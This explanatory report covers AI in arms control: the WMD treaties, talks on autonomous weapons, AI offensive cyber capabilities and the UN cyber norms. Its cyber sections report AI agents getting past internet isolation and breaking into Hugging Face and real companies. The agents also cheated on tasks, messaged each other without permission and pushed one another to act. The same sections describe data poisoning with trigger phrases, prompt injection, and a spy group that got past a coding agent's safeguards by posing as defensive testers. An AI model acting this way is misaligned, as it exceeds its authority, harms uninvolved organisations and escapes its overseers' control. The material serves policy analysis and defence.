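# Cybersecurity and Autonomous Weapons as Entry Points for AI in Arms Control, and Their Lessons for Weapons of Mass Destruction

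## Arms control, weapons of mass destruction and how AI entered the debate

Arms control consists of agreements by which states limit the weapons they develop, hold, transfer or use. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) includes rules on research, production, fielding and employment, so an agreement can apply at any stage of a weapon's life. Agreements may be legally binding or rest on political promises. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human intelligence. Diplomats came to it late, through debates on two other subjects, cyberattacks and weapons that choose their own targets. Both debates are more recent than the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

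### What arms control does

The most familiar arms control agreements cap the number of weapons. New START, for example, limited the nuclear warheads of the United States and Russia until it expired in February 2026. Other agreements abolish a type of weapon. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which lasted until 2019, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Others let states keep a weapon but limit its use. Many parties to the Geneva Protocol of 1925 renounced gas warfare but went on stockpiling gas.

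Arms control can also keep one side from misreading the other, without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe such steps, known as confidence-building measures, as a way to lower risk through transparency and cooperation. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, for instance, set common rules for close encounters between American and Soviet crews without requiring either navy to give up ships. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* contains a proposal for a similar agreement on autonomous military systems.

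Rivals accept limits because an arms race can leave both of them worse off. Fujimoto and Benz trace the main Cold War treaties to a period in which the two superpowers kept building larger weapons, putting more warheads on each missile and improving their defences, until the competition destabilised deterrence. The treaties limited or removed the weapons and defences that were most destabilising. Many attempts at arms control fail, and *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes success or failure to two conditions, desirability and feasibility. Governments judge desirability by weighing a weapon's military value against its horrors, such as cruelty to soldiers or indiscriminate killing, and against the instability it may cause. Feasibility depends, among other things, on whether they can clearly define what they are giving up.

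### Three treaties on weapons of mass destruction

The category of weapons of mass destruction goes back to 1948, when a UN commission listed atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect (Tuzmukhamedov, 2021).

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. The nuclear-weapon states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other parties promise not to make, receive or seek them. The treaty also gives every party a right to civilian nuclear technology and obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (UN Office for Disarmament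 Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that non-nuclear states do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use to bombs, but the treaty does not assign anyone to check whether the nuclear-weapon states disarm.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972, after negotiators had separated biological from chemical weapons because linking the two was delaying agreement on both. Its 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy or convert any they have. The ban has no list of forbidden agents and covers microbes and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Nobody checks compliance, but a party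 that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since 1986 the parties have exchanged data on laboratories and defence programmes, but their attempt to negotiate a verification protocol failed. A working group is still negotiating on compliance, verification and other matters. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group ended its August session with five negotiating days left before it must report to a review conference in 2027.

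The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), signed in Paris in January 1993, has an inspectorate, which the biological treaty lacks. Its parties may not develop, produce, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy old stocks and the plants that made them. As in the biological treaty, the definition of a weapon depends on purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Kiribati's law on the convention, in the legal database PacLII, exempts toxic chemicals meant for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a shell. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks compliance through declarations and inspections. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* also describes the challenge inspection, a surprise visit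 that any party can request and the inspected party may not refuse.

Negotiators wrote these treaties for governments between the 1960s and the early 1990s, mostly to cover things that an inspector can weigh or sample. None of the treaties mentions AI, but their bans still cover what AI might help to produce. A state that used a model to design a new toxin for hostile use would break the BWC just as if it had found the toxin in soil. The treaties do not cover the model itself or the company that trained it. They also do not cover software that a president might rely on to judge whether a missile attack is under way, since the NPT has no rules on how its nuclear-armed parties decide to launch. Fujimoto and Benz, following an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point to three differences that make it hard to repeat the nuclear approach with AI. Governments led the development of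 nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Bombs need large physical plants, while AI is digital. AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

Amending the treaties is a poor way to close the gap. An amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board. No party proposed an amendment to the BWC in its first 45 years. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, has an agenda item on new types of weapons of mass destruction, which seems the natural place to discuss AI. But *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2023), a survey by a former British disarmament diplomat for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes the Conference's discussions on emerging technology as "an exercise in risk flagging".

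### The two routes to the diplomats

Russia raised the security of information systems at the UN General Assembly in 1998. In 2004 a first UN group of governmental experts, a small committee of state delegates, began to discuss how states should behave in computer networks, but it ended the following year without an agreed report. Later groups agreed on reports in 2010 and 2013, and in the second they affirmed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. These talks were about conduct, and AI came into them later as one more kind of software for attack and defence. The focus on conduct suited AI because a norm against disabling a hospital's network applies whether a person or a program does it. GCSP notes that the UN's more recent working groups on cyber and space also look for common understandings of behaviour "rather than the technology itself".

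The other route began with academics. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) dates the first efforts at global regulation of military AI from about then. A UN special rapporteur called for an expert group on robotic weapons in 2010. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic demanded a pre-emptive ban, and two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force".

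In April 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) asked every state to halt at least the testing, production, transfer, deployment and use of these weapons until there was an international framework. His main argument was about timing. Little is known of a technology's risks before it exists, but once it does, the people who profit from it may be strong enough to prevent control. Heyns also raised a difficulty that persists, which is that such robots combine many technologies with many uses. He thought there were strong arguments for regulating intent or use rather than the machine. The general purpose criterion in the chemical and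 biological treaties follows much the same reasoning.

States discussed the report at the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, an account by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, counts 24 participating states. Pakistan wanted a preemptive ban like the one on blinding lasers. Only Britain rejected the moratorium, arguing that existing law was enough. Brazil and France suggested moving the matter to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular arms such as incendiary weapons. The CCW's parties agreed on 15 November to hold an informal meeting of experts, and Arms Control Today's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* quotes a campaigner who was struck by how little opposition there had been. The meeting took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014.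 Under the mandate in UNODA's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the French chairman reported on his own responsibility, so delegations did not have to approve the text. The talks have continued in some form since.

The change of forum also narrowed the subject. Heyns had written about policing as well as war, but the CCW belongs to the law of war and covers only conventional arms. Delegates in Geneva therefore discussed AI as a component of conventional weapons. AI that might help a laboratory make a pathogen, or advise a government in a nuclear crisis, was outside their remit.

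### Component, tool and adviser

That leaves three distinct roles for AI. As a weapon component, AI performs part of the weapon's function, such as recognising a tank and steering a drone into it. As a tool for making weapons, it helps someone design or produce an agent and may never be used on a battlefield. As an adviser, it sorts information and recommends a course of action to people who formally still decide. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan et al., 2025) gives examples of AI advisers in current armies. Israel has used a program named The Gospel to preselect targets in Gaza, and the US Army's Project Convergence aims to cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. At that speed, it becomes hard to distinguish an adviser from a weapon component.

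The law already treats autonomous weapons and advisory systems differently. Parties to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of every new weapon, and a system that finds and attacks targets by itself almost certainly counts as one. Reinhold and colleagues report that lawyers disagree about whether an advisory system counts.

The main concern about AI differs across fields of arms control. The CCW talks focus on AI as a component of weapons. For chemical and biological weapons, the worry is mostly that people will use AI as a tool to make them, and for nuclear weapons, mostly that AI will advise decision-makers. Cyber operations involve at least two roles, since a model can write the attack code and an AI agent can carry out the intrusion. A rule that works for one role may be useless for another. For example, requiring an officer to approve each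 strike does not stop a chemist from asking a model for a recipe.

### Lessons drawn from the bomb

Scholars who first compared the old treaties with the new technology looked to the treaties for lessons. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, drew three lessons from the control of nuclear weapons. One was that norms can slow or counter the spread of a weapon once states build them into institutions, and the NPT is the usual example. Another was that epistemic communities, organised networks of experts whose knowledge governments rely on, can in his view set arms control in motion. As a small illustration, Heyns spoke on robot weapons less than three weeks before his report came out, at a workshop of Pugwash, the movement that scientists founded in 1957 to reduce the nuclear danger.

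Maas's remaining lesson was a warning based on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that accidents are normal in complex, tightly linked systems because small faults combine in ways nobody foresees. Maas expected many military uses of AI to be of this kind, and concluded that assurances of "meaningful human control" were largely inadequate. This finding was awkward because campaigners had been asking for exactly that control since 2013. Heyns had partly anticipated it, writing that a supervisor with the power to override a robot may in practice be unable to use it, because the machine decides too fast and on information the supervisor cannot see.

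Experts still disagree about how far the nuclear comparison holds. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), extended it to AI safety in general but acknowledged that other experts find it an irrelevant distraction. Fujimoto and Benz concede that no analogy is perfect but keep this one, partly because AI researchers already know it. In Chesterman's reading of his 2025 book, Maas now finds grounds for both optimism and pessimism in the record of arms control, and doubts that states can usefully ban AI techniques, which are either dual-use or hard to tie to a particular harm.

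Cyber diplomats have spent two decades discussing tools that anyone can copy and that private firms often own, and delegates to the CCW have argued since 2014 over what a human must do before a machine may kill. Parties to the NPT, the BWC and the CWC now face similar problems. The two newer debates may offer lessons for these older treaties, although neither the UN's cyber talks nor the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons have yet produced a treaty.

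## What AI changes in cyber attack and defence

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage other people's systems. Most known operations have been espionage, political influence or minor attacks. In *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, Reinhold and Reuter (2022) point to only a few cases in which attackers built and used software meant to destroy. Stuxnet is the best known, and its makers did not use AI.

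### Stuxnet, a weapon built by hand

The United States and Israel built Stuxnet to sabotage a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It covertly changed settings in the software that controlled the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and wrecked some of them. Reinhold and Reuter call the attack "hand-crafted" and argue that it forced governments to recognise how much they depended on vulnerable computers.

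The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so Stuxnet's designers made it copy itself from computer to computer to reach them. It spread far beyond the plant. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. Hardly any were damaged, because the destructive part ran only where it found the same arrangement of industrial controllers as in the plant. The designers had fixed in advance what Stuxnet would do, even though they lost control of its spread.

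Some later attackers were less careful. In 2017 the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world through a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own use, and caused heavy commercial losses.

### From choosing a target to causing damage

An attacker chooses and studies a target, finds a flaw in its software, gains entry, moves through the network and causes the intended effect, which may be only copying files. AI now contributes to every stage, but more to some than to others.

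AI is well suited to studying a target, which means piecing together scattered information about an organisation's machines and staff. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a test in which its engineers placed an AI agent, a model that plans and acts through software tools by itself, in a closed environment on the institute's own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. People still decide whom to attack and why, and for a state that decision is political and legal as well as technical.

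AI has not progressed equally at finding software flaws and exploiting them. The American company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found more than 500 zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, in well-tested open-source programs. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected companies so that they could secure their products. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. Part of the rise may have come from people searching harder, helped by Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use of its models. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that earlier AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found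 one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Someone who knows the code must still check such reports. Epoch AI thinks the newer model is better at finding flaws mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and ranks flaws better, which saves human time.

The gains are clearer at the next stage, breaking in, for which an attacker needs an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make the software misbehave. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of them on building exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, covers a newer model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Irregular set it 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, and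 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One success, against a browser component, worked only because the testers had switched off a protective layer that ordinary users have. The hardest targets therefore still seem to need human experts. Many intruders avoid the need for an exploit by tricking an employee into giving up a password.

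Once inside a network, an intruder has to move from machine to machine. AISI tests this ability on a "cyber range", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that results improved steadily with the computing budget and showed no sign of levelling off. According to AISI, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. These simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones because nobody is defending them and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. In Irregular's separate test of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and its predecessor 51, although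 Astra had improved on almost everything else. A skilled human operator probably still adds most when an intruder has to stay unnoticed for months in a monitored network.

The final stage, causing the effect, set Stuxnet apart. AISI's second range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Attacking a real plant would be harder, since Stuxnet's designers had to know how the centrifuges would fail. People also choose the effect and its timing, and should judge who else it might harm.

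All these scores need some care, because cheating can inflate them and tight budgets can lower them. AISI found cheating in every one of its own cyber evaluations. Irregular tested how well GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, finds flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Such scores overstate how well a model would do on unfamiliar code. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to estimate the length of task, measured in expert working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised the limit on the text the model could process from two million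 to ten million tokens (word fragments). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus's estimate that this task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

### Campaigns and accidents

Attackers already use AI agents in real operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. It had broken the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told the agent that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making decisions at perhaps four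 to six points in each campaign. The agent also made up some results, such as login details that did not work. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used the same agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed intrusions that nobody had ordered. OpenAI had been testing several models, which had fewer safeguards than its public products, on 898 tasks that required them to exploit software flaws. The models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this to agents looking for ways to cheat on tasks they could not solve. The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another, which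 OpenAI had not permitted, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued. An OpenAI team had noticed the messages in late May, but the managers who handled a related fault in early July did not know what the messages meant. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, about a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face.

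Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the cause to a misconfiguration. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet and treated real systems as part of the exercise. They used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

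The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained login credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had noted in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

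Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models but warns that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish it. Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that others will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. In an accident during a routine AISI test, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

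Stuxnet's designers specified the conditions under which it would do damage, but an AI agent relies on its own judgement of where it is. In Anthropic's cases, that judgement was wrong for most of each run. No state chose the victims, and the UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace mostly concern what states do or knowingly allow. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had not noticed the intrusions. A government agency that found such an intruder during a crisis would have little reason to suspect an accident.

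### How far open-weight models trail

The strongest models run on their developers' computers, so developers can monitor their use, block some requests and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. How quickly open-weight models catch up therefore matters to anyone who hopes to contain a dangerous capability by limiting access to models.

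Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that, as of 16 October 2026, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Three months earlier, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. AISI compared GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as models released four months before it, and it got as far on the simulated networks as one released almost seven months before it. The two estimates rest on different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened over the summer.

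If Epoch AI's figure held, a downloadable model would match GPT-6 Astra in spring 2027. AISI cautions against such extrapolation because the open models it tested had caught up only with closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before the large jump in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber operations when it was released, but "still significantly less capable" than the best closed American models.

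*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes from the narrowing gap between open and closed models that restricting access to the strongest closed models no longer achieves much. That goes too far if the gap gives defenders half a year in which only they have the better tools, but the restrictions do little once an open model catches up. The open models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's testers, and a long attack run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, against about $85 for comparable closed models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions. These discussions show interest but are not yet evidence of a campaign.

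### Finding and fixing flaws first

Defenders can use the same skills to search their own software. Over two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. The model found 22, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. People were essential here too, as Mozilla's staff explained which findings were worth reporting and shipped the fixes to hundreds of millions of users in the next version. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits later progress to better models and to better ways of steering them and filtering out useless reports.

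Defenders can also use AI to look for mistakes in how they have set up their systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI had several leading models search a copy of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that models did the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weak points) in under three weeks.

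Searching for flaws cannot prove that none are left. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of flaw by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Historically this has taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI could reduce this work, and nobody would have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a computer checks it. A proof covers only the property that somebody chose to state, so a proof about memory errors does not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

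### The dispute over attack and defence

Attackers and defenders can both use these tools, and experts disagree about who gains more. OpenAI is hopeful that advanced models should help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Defenders have some advantages. They can read their own source code, they often get the strongest models first, and a single repair protects every user who installs it.

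Users still have to install a fix, and attackers can use the delay. In a report published on 29 October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats. According to Uren, AI is shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it.

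Safeguards on models make the balance between attack and defence harder to judge. Fortune (2026) reported that when Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's agents, one model's safeguards hampered its defenders, so they switched to an open model from Z.ai. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, concluded that every defender should have broad access to AI. But a model without those safeguards would also help an intruder. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received.

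Test scores cannot settle whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because they mostly measure attack. Of the roughly fifteen sets of tests in Epoch AI's index, only one deals explicitly with defence. Sceptics note that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and no cyber catastrophe followed. Epoch AI accepts this but still expects wide access to Mythos-class models to lead to many more successful attacks unless organisations repair flaws much faster.

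Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on what is under attack. A browser that updates itself within days can benefit from AI on balance. A controller in a power station, or the computer of a warship, may run for years without an update, so making flaws easier to find mostly helps the attacker. AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. A government that does this, as the US National Security Agency did before WannaCry, relies on nobody else finding the flaw, and automated search makes it more likely that someone will.

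### Attacks on the AI itself

AI is software too, and adding it to a weapon gives an enemy new ways to attack the weapon, such as tampering with the model's training data. In October 2025, AISI concluded from experiments with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that such poisoning may be easier than experts had believed. About 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. A poisoned target-recognition system might similarly learn to ignore any vehicle with a certain marking. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the fault, because testers would have no reason to use that marking.

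An attacker can also mislead a model through what it reads or sees, without altering the model itself. Agents that browse the web are open to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a page or document. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of such attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. About two in every thousand still worked, so an enemy who can try thousands of times could still succeed. Messages from other machines can also mislead an agent. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, and another urged it on and set a deadline of six minutes. Drones that coordinate among themselves could pass on a mistaken or forged order in the same way, and the enemy also controls much of what their cameras see.

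Stealing an AI system's model makes the system easier to deceive. Reinhold and Reuter explain that an attacker who obtains a model and its training data can build a copy and work out how the original will respond to any input. The attacker can then prepare an attack that the system will miss or misinterpret, and test it in private. OpenAI encrypts stored versions of Astra partly to prevent theft. If a military builds a weapon on an open-weight model, its opponents already have much of what they need to make a copy.

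These weaknesses are harder to repair than ordinary software flaws, which programmers can often fix by correcting a faulty line of code. When a trained model mistakes a bus for a tank, nobody can point to a line that causes the error, so engineers may have to retrain and retest the model while the weapon is in service. A human supervisor may not catch the error in time, as Heyns warned in 2013.

Deception can also lead a government to blame the wrong party for a cyberattack. States increasingly need automated help to identify attackers, and Reinhold and Reuter warn that an attacker could plant false evidence to mislead the AI. This mistake would be most dangerous if the attack reached the systems that control nuclear weapons. Klare (2023) warns in *Assessing the Dangers* that a state that detected such interference during a crisis might mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike and launch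 its own weapons first.

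## Voluntary norms, contact points and hotlines in cyberspace

A government that blames the wrong country for a cyberattack may retaliate against it. Diplomats at the UN have been trying to make such mistakes less likely since Russia raised the subject there in 1998. They have agreed on how states should behave in computer networks and whom to contact when something goes wrong, but they have not limited the software that states may write or keep.

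### Why the UN regulates behaviour

Russia wanted binding rules from the start, and its first draft resolution called for "international legal regimes" to secure information systems. The United States and other, mainly Western, countries objected. Russia settled for "international principles", and the General Assembly adopted the text by consensus, according to PIR Center's *Chapter 6. International Information Security and Russia’s National Interests*. In 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct under which states would promise not to spread "information weapons". Western governments distrusted the phrase because it might cover news and political speech as well as malicious code.

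A narrower term such as "cyber weapon" is also hard to define, because intruders and defenders use many of the same programs to search a network for weak points. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) list "What is an 'arm'?" among the questions that digital technology raises for arms control. They conclude that two decades of attempts to apply traditional arms control approaches to digital technology had struggled.

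Delegates could agree on conduct without answering that question. Between 2004 and 2021 six groups of governmental experts met, each with 15 to 25 states and each bound to report by consensus. Two of them failed. The most productive group, with 20 members including the United States, Russia and China, agreed in 2015 on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour. A norm in this sense is a recommendation. It creates no legal duty, and it leaves existing duties, such as the ban on the use of force, as they were. In short form, states should:

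- cooperate to make the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs) more stable and secure;
- after an incident, consider all relevant information, including the context and the difficulty of finding out who did it;
- not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts through ICTs;
- exchange information and help one another against criminal and terrorist use of ICTs;
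- respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- not damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
- protect the supply chain of ICT products and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
- encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and share remedies;
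- not attack another state's computer emergency response teams, nor use their own teams for attacks.

The norm against damaging critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and hospitals, covers only activity that violates a state's obligations under international law and intentionally damages or impairs the infrastructure. A state that hacks into a foreign power grid and studies it without damaging it, perhaps to prepare for sabotage in a later war, can argue that it has kept to the norm, as can a state whose software accidentally causes a blackout. In wartime, the law sometimes allows an attack on a power station. Each state also decides for itself which of its services are critical.

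The norm on assistance allows a victim to ask for help in dealing with an attack, or to ask the state where the attack originates to stop it. The request must be "appropriate", and the state that receives it may take its own sovereignty into account, so a reluctant government can find a reason to do little. The norm still gives victims an agreed basis for asking, which they would otherwise lack.

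The norm on software flaws is meant to ensure that the people who can fix a flaw learn of it before attackers do. States should encourage such reporting, but the norm does not require governments to report flaws their own agencies discover, and intelligence services still keep some of them secret. States can also use reporting laws for other purposes. Since September 2021, China has required companies to tell a government ministry about a flaw in their products within 48 hours of learning of it. Microsoft has suggested that this rule helps the Chinese state collect flaws for its own attacks. AI models now find flaws by the hundred, so it matters a great deal who learns of them first.

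One of the expert groups broke up in 2017 over how international law applies, including whether a state may respond to a cyber operation in self-defence. The next year the General Assembly set up both a new expert group, which the United States favoured, and a rival open-ended working group, which Russia had proposed and any UN member could join. Both endorsed the 11 norms in 2021. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, a second working group then held 11 sessions under Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, ending in July 2025. In its final report, reproduced by compliancehub.wiki (2025), states reaffirmed the norms and recognised that they could develop more over time. The report discusses AI only briefly, covering the safety and security of AI systems and their training data.

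### A permanent forum with an old quarrel

In the same report, states agreed to set up a permanent UN body on the subject, the first of its kind. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts this agreement as a major outcome of four years' work. The General Assembly established the body, called the Global Mechanism, in late 2025, and El Salvador's UN ambassador, Egriselda López, chairs it for the first two years. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* lists its five subjects as threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity building (help for states that lack skills or equipment). It holds a plenary every year, and in 2030 states will review how it works.

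The Mechanism has no closing date, so it can take up technologies that nobody foresaw when states designed it. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points to a drawback of this permanence: the working group produced its results because its sessions were about to expire. The Mechanism also decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

The first plenary took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. López confirmed the leaders of two thematic groups, in which diplomats and experts are to meet informally between plenaries. Australia and Egypt lead the group on emerging threats and technologies that affect critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on the basic capacities states need to protect that infrastructure and carry out the norms. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those who argued that member states,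 not the chair, should choose these leaders. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* also reports that delegations including France, Japan and Brazil described AI as a force multiplier that speeds up malicious operations, automates the search for flaws, makes convincing fraud cheap and lets less skilled attackers take part. Some states did not want the Mechanism to repeat the work of other UN bodies on AI governance. López may be able to keep the two efforts separate, or connect them, because she also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva two weeks before the plenary.

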